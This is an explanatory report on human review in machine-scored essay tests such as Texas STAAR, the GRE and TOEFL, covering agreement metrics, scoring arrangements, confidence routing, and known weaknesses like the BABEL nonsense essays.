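# Human review in machine-scored high-stakes essay tests

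## How essays are scored by machines and people

A high-stakes essay test is a written examination whose result decides something important for the writer or the writer's school. A school-leaving examination can determine whether a pupil graduates. Universities and professional schools use essay scores in admissions, and a government may require a language certificate for a visa. In parts of the United States, pupils' results also count towards their school's public rating.

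Many large testing programmes now have software score these essays first. People then score only the answers that the software handles badly, a random sample, or the papers on which somebody appeals. Combining machine and human scores is usually called hybrid scoring, and opinions differ on what the human share is worth. Some hold that people remain in charge, since the software imitates their scores and they can overrule it. Others consider the human part a formality. A third view is that human scorers are less reliable than the software, so more human reading might make the scores worse.

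### Rubrics and scorers

Testing programmes hire and train people, called scorers, to score answers against a rubric, a written description of what earns each number of points. In Texas, for example, an essay on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) can earn up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas, and up to two for language conventions such as grammar and spelling.

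People need more than a rubric to score essays consistently. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), educators first read answers from a field trial and agree on "anchor" answers that clearly show each score point, with notes explaining why. New scorers study the anchors and score practice sets, and only those who then pass a qualification set go on to score the test.

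Much of the scoring still depends on judgement. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on that spring's reading and writing tests, an essay can have a controlling idea and still earn zero for ideas if, for instance, it has no introduction or conclusion and develops little. It then also gets zero for conventions, even if its spelling is correct. Two well-trained people can disagree about what counts as "little".

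### Fitting an engine to human scores

An engine is software that scores written answers after its developers have fitted it to answers that people scored. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a handbook from ETS, the organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL tests, describes two steps in this scoring. One algorithm turns the essay into numbers, called features, and another turns the features into a score.

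Project Essay Grade, the first automated essay scoring system, dates from 1966 and used features like word count, sentence length and punctuation (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*). Developers of an engine like this weight the features so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the scores that people gave. If people tended to give high scores to long essays with few spelling errors, length will probably get a positive weight and spelling errors a negative one. The engine then applies the same weights to every new essay. ETS's engine, e-rater, uses features closer to those a teacher would name, including grammar, usage, mechanics and vocabulary sophistication.

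Developers test a scoring engine on human-scored essays that they did not use to fit it. In Texas, they used 70 per cent of the answers to build the models, 15 per cent to combine them and 15 per cent to evaluate the engine. Measurement Incorporated, a company that sells such scoring, checks a new model on about 300 unseen answers. The engine predicts the score that a trained person would give. Its standard of essay quality comes only from human scores, and ETS acknowledges that an engine fitted to biased scores will reproduce the bias.

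Engines built on language models produce features differently. A model such as BERT is already trained on a very large body of general text, and it converts an essay into long lists of numbers that reflect each word in its context. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting it on scored essays. They do not pick the features by hand and cannot easily list them afterwards. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* that most models of this type accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the engine may not process the end of a long essay. In the collection they used, nearly 2,700 essays ran past 512 words. They got better results by combining the outputs of several language models.

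Generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT, need even less preparation. A developer can give the model a rubric and an essay and ask for a score, with few or no scored examples.

### Three measures of agreement

Test agencies judge a scoring engine mainly by how closely its scores match human ones, and they rely mostly on three statistics. Exact agreement is the percentage of essays that get the same score from two human scorers, or from a human scorer and the engine. The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement corrected for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

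Suppose two readers score the same ten essays from 1 to 6. The numbers are invented.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Second reader | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |

The two readers' average scores are identical, so the SMD is 0, but the readers gave the same score to only four of the ten essays, an exact agreement of 40 per cent. QWK uses the square of the gap between the two scores on each essay. The readers differed by one point on the other six essays, so the average squared gap is 0.6. If the second reader's ten scores were assigned to the essays at random, the average squared gap would be 2.1. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.6/2.1, or 0.71.

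Swapping the second reader's scores on essays 1 and 10 gives essay 1 a 5 from one reader and a 2 from the other, and essay 10 a 3 and a 5. The averages do not change, so the SMD is still 0, and an agency that monitored only the averages would not notice the swap. Exact agreement falls only to 30 per cent, but QWK falls to 0.14 because the squared gaps on those two essays are now 9 and 4.

Each measure can mislead. Exact agreement depends heavily on the scale. Two people who tossed coins to award 0 or 1 would agree half the time. Some studies report correlation instead, which can make an engine look more accurate than it is. An engine that scored every essay exactly one point below the human score would have a perfect correlation and an exact agreement of zero.

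The usual thresholds compare the engine with human scorers. The Texas Education Agency expects the engine's exact agreement with scorers to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two scorers, its quadratic weighted kappa to be no more than 0.10 below theirs, and the standardized mean difference between engine and human scores to be no larger than 0.15 in either direction. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the last limit would allow an engine to score 15 of every 100 essays one point too high and the rest correctly. Because these requirements apply to a batch of essays, an engine can meet them all and still give a particular essay a badly wrong score.

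Judging an engine against the level of agreement between two human readers can make it look better than a person when it is not, which matters for the view that people are the weaker part. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) starts from a standard model in which each human score is a true score plus a random error. When two readers are compared with each other, both scores contain error. When an engine is compared with the average of two readers, averaging cancels part of that error, so the engine can show higher agreement than the readers do.

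In Uto's figures for ASAP, a widely used set of school essays, the QWK between two readers averaged 0.754. This can be read as meaning that about 75 per cent of the variation in one reader's scores is real and 25 per cent is error. Averaging two readers halves the error, which raises the real share to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.125), or about 86 per cent. A perfect engine would then reach a QWK of roughly 0.93, the square root of 0.86, and an engine with as much error as a single person would reach about 0.80. A fine-tuned BERT engine scored 0.752 and a stronger engine scored 0.817, though the stronger engine's target scores differed slightly. Good engines therefore seem to score these essays about as well as one human reader, but they remain well short of the 0.93 ceiling.

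In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of a French language test, scoring engines did better than human raters on every metric used. On a new set of essays, the human raters' performance dropped while the engines' rose slightly. On essays that divided the raters, though, people seemed to use information that the engines did not, and the study suggests combining the two. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that automated scores on trial essays from two national cohorts in Estonia tended to fall within the range of human scores. It still proposes keeping people in the process.

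Results for generative models are far less settled. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies and found QWK values ranging from 0.00 to 0.97. Most of those studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old models, so the low values may be a poor guide to current ones. Because the values vary so widely, a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Uto notes that fine-tuned engines still tend to do better where enough scored essays exist.

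A scoring engine may agree with human scorers as well as they agree with each other and still be less fair. ETS explains that if a programme assigns essays to scorers at random, each scorer's quirks affect writers at random. The engine's departures from human scores can be systematic, so it may mark down the same kind of writer every time. Overall agreement can hide this, so agencies have to compare human and engine scores for each group of writers. LanguageCert, which sells language tests, leaves that comparison to a third phase of its validation programme. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LanguageCert Automated Writing Scoring System* warns against treating the first phase as a definitive evaluation.

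### Four ways to divide the work

In the most cautious arrangement, a person scores every essay and the engine's score serves only as a check. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, another person reads the essay. The engine's score never counts toward the score of record, which is the final score the programme reports.

Alternatively, the programme can take a weighted average of the human and engine scores, again bringing in a second human scorer if the gap is large. Suppose both human scorers give an essay 4 and the engine gives it 2.3. If the programme averages all three scores, the writer gets 3.4. If it used the engine only as a check and averaged the two human scores, the writer would get 4. ETS expects combined scores to be more reliable than using the engine as a check, and prefers them where evidence supports the engine. Where the evidence is less clear, it considers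 the check more useful.

Under the third arrangement, the engine scores every answer and people score only those the programme sends them. Cambium Assessment, whose engine Texas uses, works this way. *Empowering Educators with Innovative AI-Based Assessment Solutions* (2023), a profile of the company by the trade association SIIA, describes how unusual or borderline answers go to human scorers. Condition codes and confidence values identify these answers. A condition code labels an unusual answer, such as one that is blank, too short, copied or off topic, and triggers either an automatic zero or a human reading. A confidence value is the engine's estimate of how likely its score is to match a human score.

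To produce confidence values, the Texas developers take essays for which they have both an engine score and a final human score, and note whether the two match. They then fit a further model that predicts a match from the pattern of the engine's outputs. An essay for which the engine rates a 3 and a 4 as almost equally probable will usually get a low value, and one for which it gives nearly all the probability to a 3 will get a high one. The programme picks a threshold and sends everything below it to people. (Texas routes a random share of answers and some condition codes as well.)

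*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports that the Intelligent Essay Assessor, an older engine, already sent low-confidence answers to human raters. The paper also cites work on short answers in which such routing cut serious errors to zero on roughly half of the test data.

Much depends on how the programme sets the confidence threshold. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes one method in which developers use trial data to find a threshold that keeps the engine's errors within a chosen limit. A programme can also send human raters the tenth of essays with the lowest confidence. This fixes the amount of human work in advance, so a poor engine gets no more human review than a good one. There is still little research on confidence estimates for large language models. No threshold helps with an essay that the engine scores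 wrongly with high confidence, because confidence-based routing never sends that essay to a person.

Finally, the engine can score alone, with people auditing a sample or hearing appeals. ETS would allow this only with good evidence for the scores and little risk that anyone will mistake them for human scores. It also calls for a tested method for catching atypical answers, and it advises having people score a sample as long as the engine is in use.

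### Four human jobs

People do four different jobs in these programmes, and the Texas programme includes all four.

Human scorers produce the scores to which developers fit the engine. This is the most influential of their jobs and the least visible to test-takers, since the essays they scored may be earlier ones by other pupils. Random slips by individual scorers partly cancel out over thousands of essays, but shared habits do not, and Uto concedes that his ceilings may be too high where scorers are biased in the same direction.

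Human scorers replace the engine's score on the papers routed to them, which directly changes the score the writer receives. Agreement between the scorers and the engine will be low on these papers, as expected, because the programme chose them for being difficult.

Human scorers mark a random sample of essays so that the agency can check how well the engine scores ordinary papers. Programmes must decide whether these human scores should also count towards results. According to ETS, counting them gives some writers a more reliable result by luck, but leaving them out throws away information. Texas counts them. The comparison can also expose drift in the human scoring, because scorers' standards shift over the months, while an unaltered engine keeps giving identical answers identical scores.

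Human scorers also handle appeals. A Texas district can ask for a person to rescore an essay, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. Appeals reach only the essays for which someone suspects the score is wrong and takes the trouble to challenge it.

### Five tests of meaningful review

Whether any of this counts as meaningful review depends on the criteria used. The five working tests below were written for this report and don't come from any statute or testing standard. Legal definitions of human involvement are a separate matter.

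1. Coverage: which papers does a person read, and who or what selects them? A large percentage can still miss the papers on which the engine is confidently wrong.
2. Independence: does the scorer reach a judgement without seeing the score that the engine or another scorer has already given? Testers call this blind scoring, and Texas withholds the engine's score from its scorers for this reason.
3. Competence and time: has the scorer shown an ability to apply this rubric, and do the working conditions leave enough minutes to read the whole essay?
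4. Authority: does the human score replace the engine's? In Texas it does. Where a programme averages the two, a scorer who is right can move the result only part of the way.
5. Correction: when a person finds an error, does the programme look for similar papers and repair those too?

Correcting scores matters more with an engine than it did with people alone, because a flaw in how the engine was fitted can recur on every essay of the same kind. If an engine scored a million essays and got one in a hundred badly wrong, 10,000 scores would be bad. Having people check a random tenth of the essays would be more than enough to reveal the problem, and would correct about 1,000 of those scores. The other 9,000 writers would keep the wrong score unless the programme went back to rescore their essays or a human scorer happened to see them for another reason.

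## The GRE, TOEFL and other admissions and visa tests

Since 2025, ETS and Pearson have moved in opposite directions on the use of people to score writing. ETS no longer appears to have a person score every answer on the TOEFL, its test of English for university study. Pearson used to score essays on PTE Academic, a rival test, with software alone, but has added human review. Universities often accept either test, though the essays can get very different amounts of human attention.

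### Check scoring and contributory scoring on the GRE

The GRE General Test is ETS's admissions test for graduate, business and law schools. Candidates wrote more than 1.3 million essays for it in 2012, according to ETS (2013), so having two people score each one would have required over 2.6 million readings. ETS began using its e-rater engine on GRE essays in 2008, which made most second readings unnecessary.

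Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a method called check scoring. A person and the e-rater engine each score the essay. If the two scores are close enough, ETS uses only the human score. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores.

In 2015 PowerScore, a test-preparation company, put the limit at half a point on the six-point scale. It also reported that check scoring gave the same result as human-only scoring about 98 per cent of the time. This agreement is limited evidence of e-rater's accuracy, because both methods use only human scores in the reported score.

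Contributory scoring averages the engine's score into the result. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide from another test-preparation company, ETS does this if the human and e-rater scores "closely agree" and otherwise averages two human scores, as in check scoring.

Suppose a scorer gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 3.2. A second scorer, if ETS called on one, would give it 5. These numbers are invented. The GRE reports writing scores in half-point steps, so the essay could end up with any of three results:

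| Gap that brings in a second scorer | Check scoring | Contributory scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More than half a point | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| More than one point | 4.0 | 3.5 |

With the half-point limit, the gap of 0.8 is large enough to require a second scorer, and both methods average the 4 and the 5. With a one-point limit, nobody else reads the essay. The final score is then 4 under check scoring, while contributory scoring averages 4 and 3.2 to get 3.6 and rounds it to 3.5.

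The size of the limit can matter more than the choice of method. In an equal average, the engine can move the result by at most half the limit. With a half-point limit, that is a quarter of a point, which rounding to the nearest half point usually removes. Contributory scoring is therefore very close to check scoring when the limit is tight, but the engine can affect the score meaningfully when the limit is loose.

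ETS now publishes much less about the GRE rule. In the scoring passage of its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), ETS says only that essays are evaluated on a six-point scale, "including receiving a score from the e-rater® scoring engine". The passage mentions neither a human scorer nor a limit on disagreement between scores. The same wording appears in *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*. "Including" suggests that the engine's score is not the only one, and a person probably still scores each essay. But a candidate can't tell from this wording whether the engine's score counts towards the result, or how large a disagreement must be before someone else reads the essay.

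According to ETS, content experts and analysts using similarity-detection software also review every GRE essay for copied work. This review doesn't give the essay a second score.

The scoring rule has mattered more since September 2023, when ETS cut the GRE writing section from two essays to one. A scorer who was a point too harsh on one of the two essays lowered the average by half a point. The same mistake now lowers the score by a full point, unless a second reading reduces the error.

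ETS estimates the standard error of a GRE writing score at 0.40 points. A candidate who took the test many times without improving would score within 0.4 points of their own average roughly two-thirds of the time. The standard error of the difference between two candidates' scores is 0.57 points, so a half-point gap between two applicants could easily be noise. In the example above, the scoring rule alone created a gap of that size.

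### What ETS learned from the check

When ETS revised the GRE in 2011, it had to decide again whether e-rater could replace one of two human scorers. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, compared check scoring with scoring by people alone. (The study did not compare it with contributory scoring.)

The researchers worked in four phases. They first established that the human scores were consistent enough to fit an engine to. They then tried eight versions of the engine for each of the two essay types, some fitted to a single question and others to many questions at once. A general version did well enough that they didn't need a separate engine for each question. In the third phase, they evaluated the engine again on essays by people who took the test in spring 2012.

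In the last phase, the researchers deliberately biased the engine to simulate what would happen if ETS had fitted it to essays by weaker candidates. This increased the need for extra human readings by 5 to 8 per cent. The final writing scores nevertheless agreed better with all-human scoring than before, because the biased engine disagreed with people more often and every disagreement beyond the limit triggered another human reading.

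A strong argument for check scoring is that if the engine gets worse, ETS pays for more readings and the candidate's score doesn't suffer. But if the human scorer and the engine make the same mistake, their scores agree and nobody else reads the essay. This could happen quite often where the engine has learned a habit that scorers share.

Check scoring also helped with a fairness problem. On the GRE before its revision, e-rater and human scorers gave noticeably different average scores to essays from certain demographic groups. The check kept those differences from harming candidates' results. Under contributory scoring, a difference too small to bring in a second scorer would have partly entered the result.

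The case for contributory scoring is that averaging one person's score with a reasonably accurate second score reduces the effect of random error in that person's judgement. ETS researchers later argued for using contributory scoring on the two-essay GRE.

How much a second score from an engine helps depends on how good the engine is. In early ETS research on the GRE's argument essays, two people's scores correlated at 0.81, while a person's score and e-rater's correlated at 0.76. On the issue essays, e-rater's scores agreed with a person's as often as two people's scores agreed with each other. These figures suggest that e-rater's score was a useful second opinion, though slightly weaker than another person's on the argument essays.

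### TOEFL after the 2026 redesign

Until recently, ETS had a person score every TOEFL writing answer. Under the rule in ETS's *Our human-in-the-loop process for scoring* (2024), the AI engine and a person both scored each response, and a second person scored it if the two disagreed.

ETS launched a redesigned TOEFL on 21 January 2026. *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren et al., 2026), a report from the rival test IELTS, describes the changes, which include a shorter test and a different way of reporting scores. In the writing section, test takers now complete ten exercises that involve putting jumbled words in order, write an email and contribute to an online class discussion. The word-order exercises have fixed right answers and are worth 10 of the section's 20 raw points, while the email and the discussion post are worth up to 5 points each.

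People now have a smaller role in scoring those two answers. According to the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025), they provide scores where the automated scoring "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty". Certified scorers also review a random sample to check quality and inform updates to the engine. The manual's description of this monitoring gives neither the confidence threshold nor the sample size, so the share of essays that a person reads could be large or very small.

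The manual is not entirely consistent. According to a later passage, ETS's platform sends responses to several independent raters, and more than one rater scores each test taker's responses. Read literally, this would mean that people still score at least part of everyone's test. The passage may describe only the answers that are sent to human raters, or it may be left over from the old rule.

The other evidence favours the smaller human role. If people already scored every answer, they would not need to step in when the engine lacked confidence. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) says that the AI engine scores the writing and speaking responses, while human ratings serve to train it and provide oversight.

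Outsiders had trouble confirming the change. TOEFL Resources, an independent blog, noticed an ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" and people review a sample. According to an update on the blog, ETS had not changed TOEFL scoring at that point. After a later ETS event in Japan, the blogger described the "clearest suggestion yet" that ETS would not send every response to a person. He added that he could be wrong, and that ETS had spent five years praising the use of human scorers for every answer.

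The new engine's accuracy figures look better than they are. ETS had two people score a random sample of 1,914 writing answers. The engine's scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of the two human scores, and the two human scores correlated at 0.85 with each other. This makes the engine seem slightly more accurate than a person.

But, as in Uto's comparison, an average of two human scores is easier to match than a single score. Under the same model of random error, a third person's scores would correlate with that average at about 0.88, and a perfect engine's at about 0.96. So the engine is probably slightly less accurate than a third human scorer. The gap is small, and a testing company might reasonably accept it in exchange for faster results.

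The engine also measures some qualities only indirectly. The rubric for the discussion task asks for relevant and well-elaborated explanations, which, according to Manna et al., the engine judges partly by the number of sentences, the coherence of the text and its similarity to the question. A longer answer that repeats words from the question may well be relevant and well elaborated, but it isn't necessarily so.

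### Challenging a TOEFL score

Under ETS's *TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin* (2026), a candidate can request a review of the writing score within 30 days of the test, for a fee. Scoring specialists review the answers, and the revised score becomes official whether it is higher or lower. If the score stays the same, ETS notifies the candidate within three weeks. The bulletin does not specify whether the specialists see the original score before they decide.

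Candidates lose the right to a review once they have asked ETS to send their scores to any institution. The test fee includes up to four score reports to institutions chosen in advance, so on a plain reading, a candidate who uses these free reports gives up the review before learning the score. Ordering four reports afterwards would cost US$100, at the US$25 each listed in ETS's *Understanding TOEFL Scores*, on top of the review fee. Candidates with little money are probably the least likely to keep their right to a review.

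According to ETS, the only TOEFL tests approved for Australian visas are those taken before 21 January 2026 and a separate version called TOEFL iBT Australia. ETS posts scores for the Australian version after about four to eight days, compared with about three for the ordinary test. The extra days would leave time for more human scoring, though they may have another cause.

### PTE Academic, Linguaskill and Duolingo

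Pearson built PTE Academic around automated scoring and advertised it as free of examiners' bias. The essay receives separate marks for qualities such as content, structure, grammar, vocabulary and spelling. In August 2025, Pearson added human review of the content mark for seven kinds of open-ended task, including the essay. The change mainly targeted memorised templates, which are ready-made answers with gaps for a few words about the topic.

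It makes sense to have people review content, because someone who has memorised a well-written template can earn good marks for grammar and spelling without answering the question. Under Pearson's rules, an essay that gets zero for content also gets zero for its other qualities, so a reviewer who finds no real answer can reduce the whole essay score to zero. It is less clear how many essays a person reads in full. Candidates can pay for a rescore of their open-ended answers, which may raise or lower the result.

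Cambridge's Linguaskill, an English test that universities and employers buy for groups of candidates, uses routing, in which examiners mark the answers that its engine scores with low confidence. Candidates who want to dispute a result usually have to start with the organisation that gave them the test.

Software scores the writing on the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home. Human proctors review the recorded sessions for cheating but don't grade the English. The appeals process deals mainly with results that Duolingo has refused to certify. A candidate who thinks the score is too low generally has to take the test again. Duolingo sends institutions a sample of the candidate's writing, so an admissions officer may be the first person to read it for quality.

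### Nonsense essays

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built BABEL (the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator), a program to fool essay-scoring engines. It takes up to three keywords and produces a meaningless essay of long, grammatical sentences full of rare words. Perelman submitted such essays to commercial engines, including the e-rater service that ETS sold for GRE practice, and received high scores.

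ETS illustrates how an engine like e-rater works with a fictitious admissions test. Average word length is one of the engine's features, and the developers fit the weights under a rule that none may be negative. If the other features stay the same, longer words can therefore raise the predicted score but never lower it. The engine also uses the same weights for every essay question, so they don't reflect what a good answer to a particular question would contain.

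In the same example, the developers are considering another feature, which tracks related words through the essay to measure whether the argument is coherent. That might expose a text that jumps between unrelated rare words, but it would be less useful against one that keeps repeating words from the question.

ETS answered Perelman in two ways. It said that a person also reads the essay on the real GRE, so a nonsense essay would not get through on e-rater's score alone. In 2018, Aoife Cahill of ETS and colleagues also published a method for recognising BABEL essays automatically, so that the engine could flag them. ETS's handbook also recommends checking that an engine doesn't give high scores to nonsense.

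The first answer was a good one for the GRE. Whether it works for another test depends on how that test brings in people. Suppose an engine gives a nonsense essay 5 and any competent scorer would give it 1:

| Arrangement | What happens | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Check scoring | The gap brings in a second person | 1 |
| Contributory scoring with a limit on the gap | The gap brings in a second person | 1 |
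| Simple average with no limit | One person reads it | 3 |
| Low-confidence routing plus a random sample | A person reads it only if the engine is unsure or the sample includes it | 1 or 5 |
| Engine alone | Nobody reads it | 5 |

Both GRE methods catch a BABEL essay because a person reads it regardless of the engine's score. PrepScholar makes the same point about off-topic essays. Routing may well miss a BABEL essay, since it can score very well on every feature the engine measures and so get a high confidence value. A small random sample would catch only a few of these essays.

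A detector for unusual essays improves those odds, which is why ETS's second answer matters. But a detector fitted to the output of one program may miss text produced another way. Pearson's reviewers should catch a nonsense essay if they see it, since it has no content to reward. On Linguaskill, a person would see the essay only if the engine's confidence in its score was low or another safeguard flagged it. On Duolingo, nobody would read it for scoring, although a proctor might notice someone copying it out.

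Candidates can't normally run BABEL during a supervised test, and few could memorise several hundred words of its output, so Perelman's experiment is better evidence of what a scoring engine fails to measure than of how people cheat. Memorised templates are a more practical way to exploit the same weakness, as are essays written by language models if a candidate can get them past the supervision.

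AI-written essays are much harder to recognise than BABEL's, because they make sense. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) had several language models answer GRE writing questions and compared scores from trained human raters with e-rater's. According to ETS's summary, e-rater scored the essays higher than the human raters did. Fluent, error-free prose earns credit on many of the features e-rater measures, while a person may notice that the argument is thin. ETS considers this mainly a problem for unsupervised writing. Still, if the human and e-rater scores differ by enough to matter, check scoring would again bring in another reader, but confidence-based routing might not.

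Appeals won't uncover these essays, because nobody pays to challenge a score that is too high. The last chance to catch one may come after the test, when universities and immigration offices that use ETS's verification service can read a TOEFL candidate's writing samples along with the scores. Anyone there who read a BABEL essay would probably notice the problem within a sentence or two.

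## How Texas decides which essays a person reads

In spring 2024, pupils in Texas wrote 9,690,388 answers on the state's English-language reading and writing tests, including about 3.2 million essays. People scored 28.2 per cent of the answers, and the engine alone scored the other 71.8 per cent. (The Texas Education Agency also gives the engine's share as 72.2 per cent in one place, but that would bring the total to more than 100, and the 71.8 per cent in its technical report fits the tables.) The agency published separate results for each route by which an answer could reach a person, so readers can follow an essay through the system and estimate what the rules miss.

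People scored all of these tests until December 2023. A redesign earlier that year gave STAAR six to seven times as many open-ended questions, and The Texas Tribune reported that the engine would save the agency $15 million to $20 million a year on scorers hired through a contractor. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, cites the agency's own figure of more than $15 million. The saving is relative to the cost of having people score the redesigned test, so spending didn't necessarily fall by that much.

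The Texas Education Agency tested the engine before the switch, as its *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024) confirms. According to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a leaflet from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools, the engine rescored answers from spring 2023 after people had scored them all and the results had gone out. The agency compared the two sets of scores, overall and for five groups of pupils, and concluded that the engine met its criteria. People still score every answer on the Spanish-language version of STAAR.

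### An engine built to imitate two readers

Each test has one essay question. Pupils take the tests in grades 3 to 8 and in the high-school courses English I and English II, which the technical report labels grades 9 and 10. When people score an essay, two of them read it and the agency adds their scores. This raises the maximum score for ideas from three points to six, and for conventions from two to four.

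The engine imitates this pair of readers. The developers fitted one model to the first reader's scores for ideas and another to the second reader's, and did the same for conventions. Each model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the engine gives the essay the most probable total.

In an invented example, one model gives an essay a 60 per cent chance of a 1 for ideas and a 40 per cent chance of a 2, while the other gives it 30 and 70 per cent. A total of 2 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and a total of 4 has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. A total of 3 can occur in two ways, so its probability is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.3), or 0.54. The engine gives the essay 3 out of 6.

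When testing opened on 7 April 2024, the essay models were based on answers pupils had written in a field trial two years earlier.

### Nine condition codes

The engine first checks whether an essay should get a condition code. Six of the nine codes lead to an automatic zero, and the other three send the essay to an expert scorer.

| What triggers the code | What happens | Share of essays |
|---|---|---|
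| The answer is blank | Automatic zero | 0.2% |
| It contains only a refusal, such as "I don't know", or only symbols | Automatic zero | 1.1% |
| It is longer than 30 characters and mostly in Spanish | Automatic zero | 0.1% |
| It has fewer than nine words | Automatic zero | 4.7% |
| It is mostly the same text repeated | Automatic zero | Under 0.1% |
| 80 per cent of it matches the passage, question or directions | Automatic zero | 3.9% |
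| Too few of its words appear in the essays used to fit the engine | Expert scores it | 0.2% |
| The two models' scores are more than one point apart, or a very short essay gets more than the minimum | Expert scores it | 0.9% |
| It resembles answers that people had marked with a condition code | Expert scores it | Under 0.1% |

The last three rows count only the essays that the engine's final version coded. An earlier version coded many others, and experts scored 3.7 per cent of all essays for this reason.

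About 10 per cent of essays, or some 320,000, got a zero without anyone reading them. In grade 3 the share was nearly 16 per cent. Districts might have expected otherwise, because the Texas Education Agency had said in its 2023 description of the process that answers with condition codes go to trained scorers.

Most of these zeros are probably right, since an essay of eight words could hardly develop an idea with evidence. The copying rule is riskier. If a pupil writes 400 words and 320 are quoted from the passage, the engine would give the essay zero despite the 80 original words. Human scorers have a similar code, but it applies only to an answer that "lacks any original writing". About 126,000 essays got a zero for copying, and the agency has no human scores to show how many deserved a point.

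According to slides in the Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update*, 40 per cent of English I essays got zero in spring 2024, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, when people scored everything. The figure is controversial, but the agency attributes the increase to normal variation in how hard the questions are. Automatic zeros made up 12.4 per cent of English I essays, so nobody had read nearly a third of the essays that got zero. The engine doesn't seem to have been harsher than people on the rest. Among the English I essays that both scored, the engine gave 28 per cent a zero for ideas, and people gave 32 per cent a zero.

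The three codes that bring in an expert worked very differently. One flags essays with too many unfamiliar words, and experts gave 97 to 100 per cent of these essays zero for ideas, depending on the grade. Before the test, an agency official told the Tribune that the system would not penalise pupils "who are really giving unique answers". The experts' scores suggest that this code mostly catches text that has no merit under the rubric and rarely catches inventive writing.

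Human judgement clearly mattered for the essays with unusual scores, because experts used almost the whole scale on them. In grade 10, they gave 34 per cent of these essays zero for ideas, 35 per cent two points out of six, and 17 per cent four or more.

The last code, which is meant to catch off-topic writing among other things, hardly worked. The developers need human-coded examples to fit it, and they had received too few. The final engine applied the code to 532 essays in grade 4 and one in grade 3, and about half of the grade 4 essays deserved points. In the other grades, the engine apparently had no specific way to recognise an off-topic essay.

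### The random sample and the confidence cut-off

Next, the programme sends a random sample of about a tenth of the remaining essays to people. The agency draws this sample after it removes the automatic zeros, which is consistent with the figures, since the sample was 9.0 per cent of all essays and almost exactly 10 per cent of those left. The random check therefore does not test whether the automatic zeros were right. A person would read one of those essays only if somebody asked for a rescore.

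The programme also sends the essays with the lowest confidence values to people. The developers use probit regression to predict whether the engine's score will match the human score. This method adds up the engine's outputs with fitted weights and uses the bell curve to convert the sum into a probability.

The developers do this separately for ideas and conventions. They rescale each set of results to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then add each essay's two values. People read any essay whose combined value falls below the 10th percentile.

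Here is what happened to the 3,222,575 essays:

| Route | Essays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic zero, no human reading | About 320,000 | 10.0% |
| Random sample | 291,526 | 9.0% |
| Condition code, scored by an expert | 118,963 | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 531,613 | 16.5% |
| Engine's score only | About 1.96 million | 60.8% |

The Texas Education Agency told testing coordinators in *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* that about a quarter of answers go to human scorers "for various audit purposes". That describes the random sample well enough, but people scored another 20 per cent of essays because the engine's score looked doubtful, which is closer to replacing the engine than to auditing it.

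### Refitting the engine after the test

Low-confidence essays made up 16.5 per cent of the total because two versions of the engine each flagged some. The first version scored essays during the two weeks of testing. A few days after testing closed, the developers fitted a second version to essays from the random sample, using the human scores available by then. This version rescored every essay, and its scores replaced the first version's, but essays that people had already scored kept the human score. Any essay that the second version newly flagged also went to people.

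The agency's technical advisers had recommended this refit so that the engine would reflect how pupils were writing, and how people were scoring, that spring. This was sensible, since a different group of pupils wrote the field-trial essays in 2022. But human scores arrived slowly, and only 17 per cent of the random essays were available in time for the refit.

In grade 10 the share was 6 per cent, or 2,515 essays. The developers use 70 per cent of such a set to fit the models, so about 1,760 essays determined how the engine scored more than 400,000. They held back 376 others, which they used to test the models, fit the confidence model and set its percentiles. The 10th-percentile cut-off for the whole grade therefore depended on the roughly 38 essays in that group with the lowest confidence.

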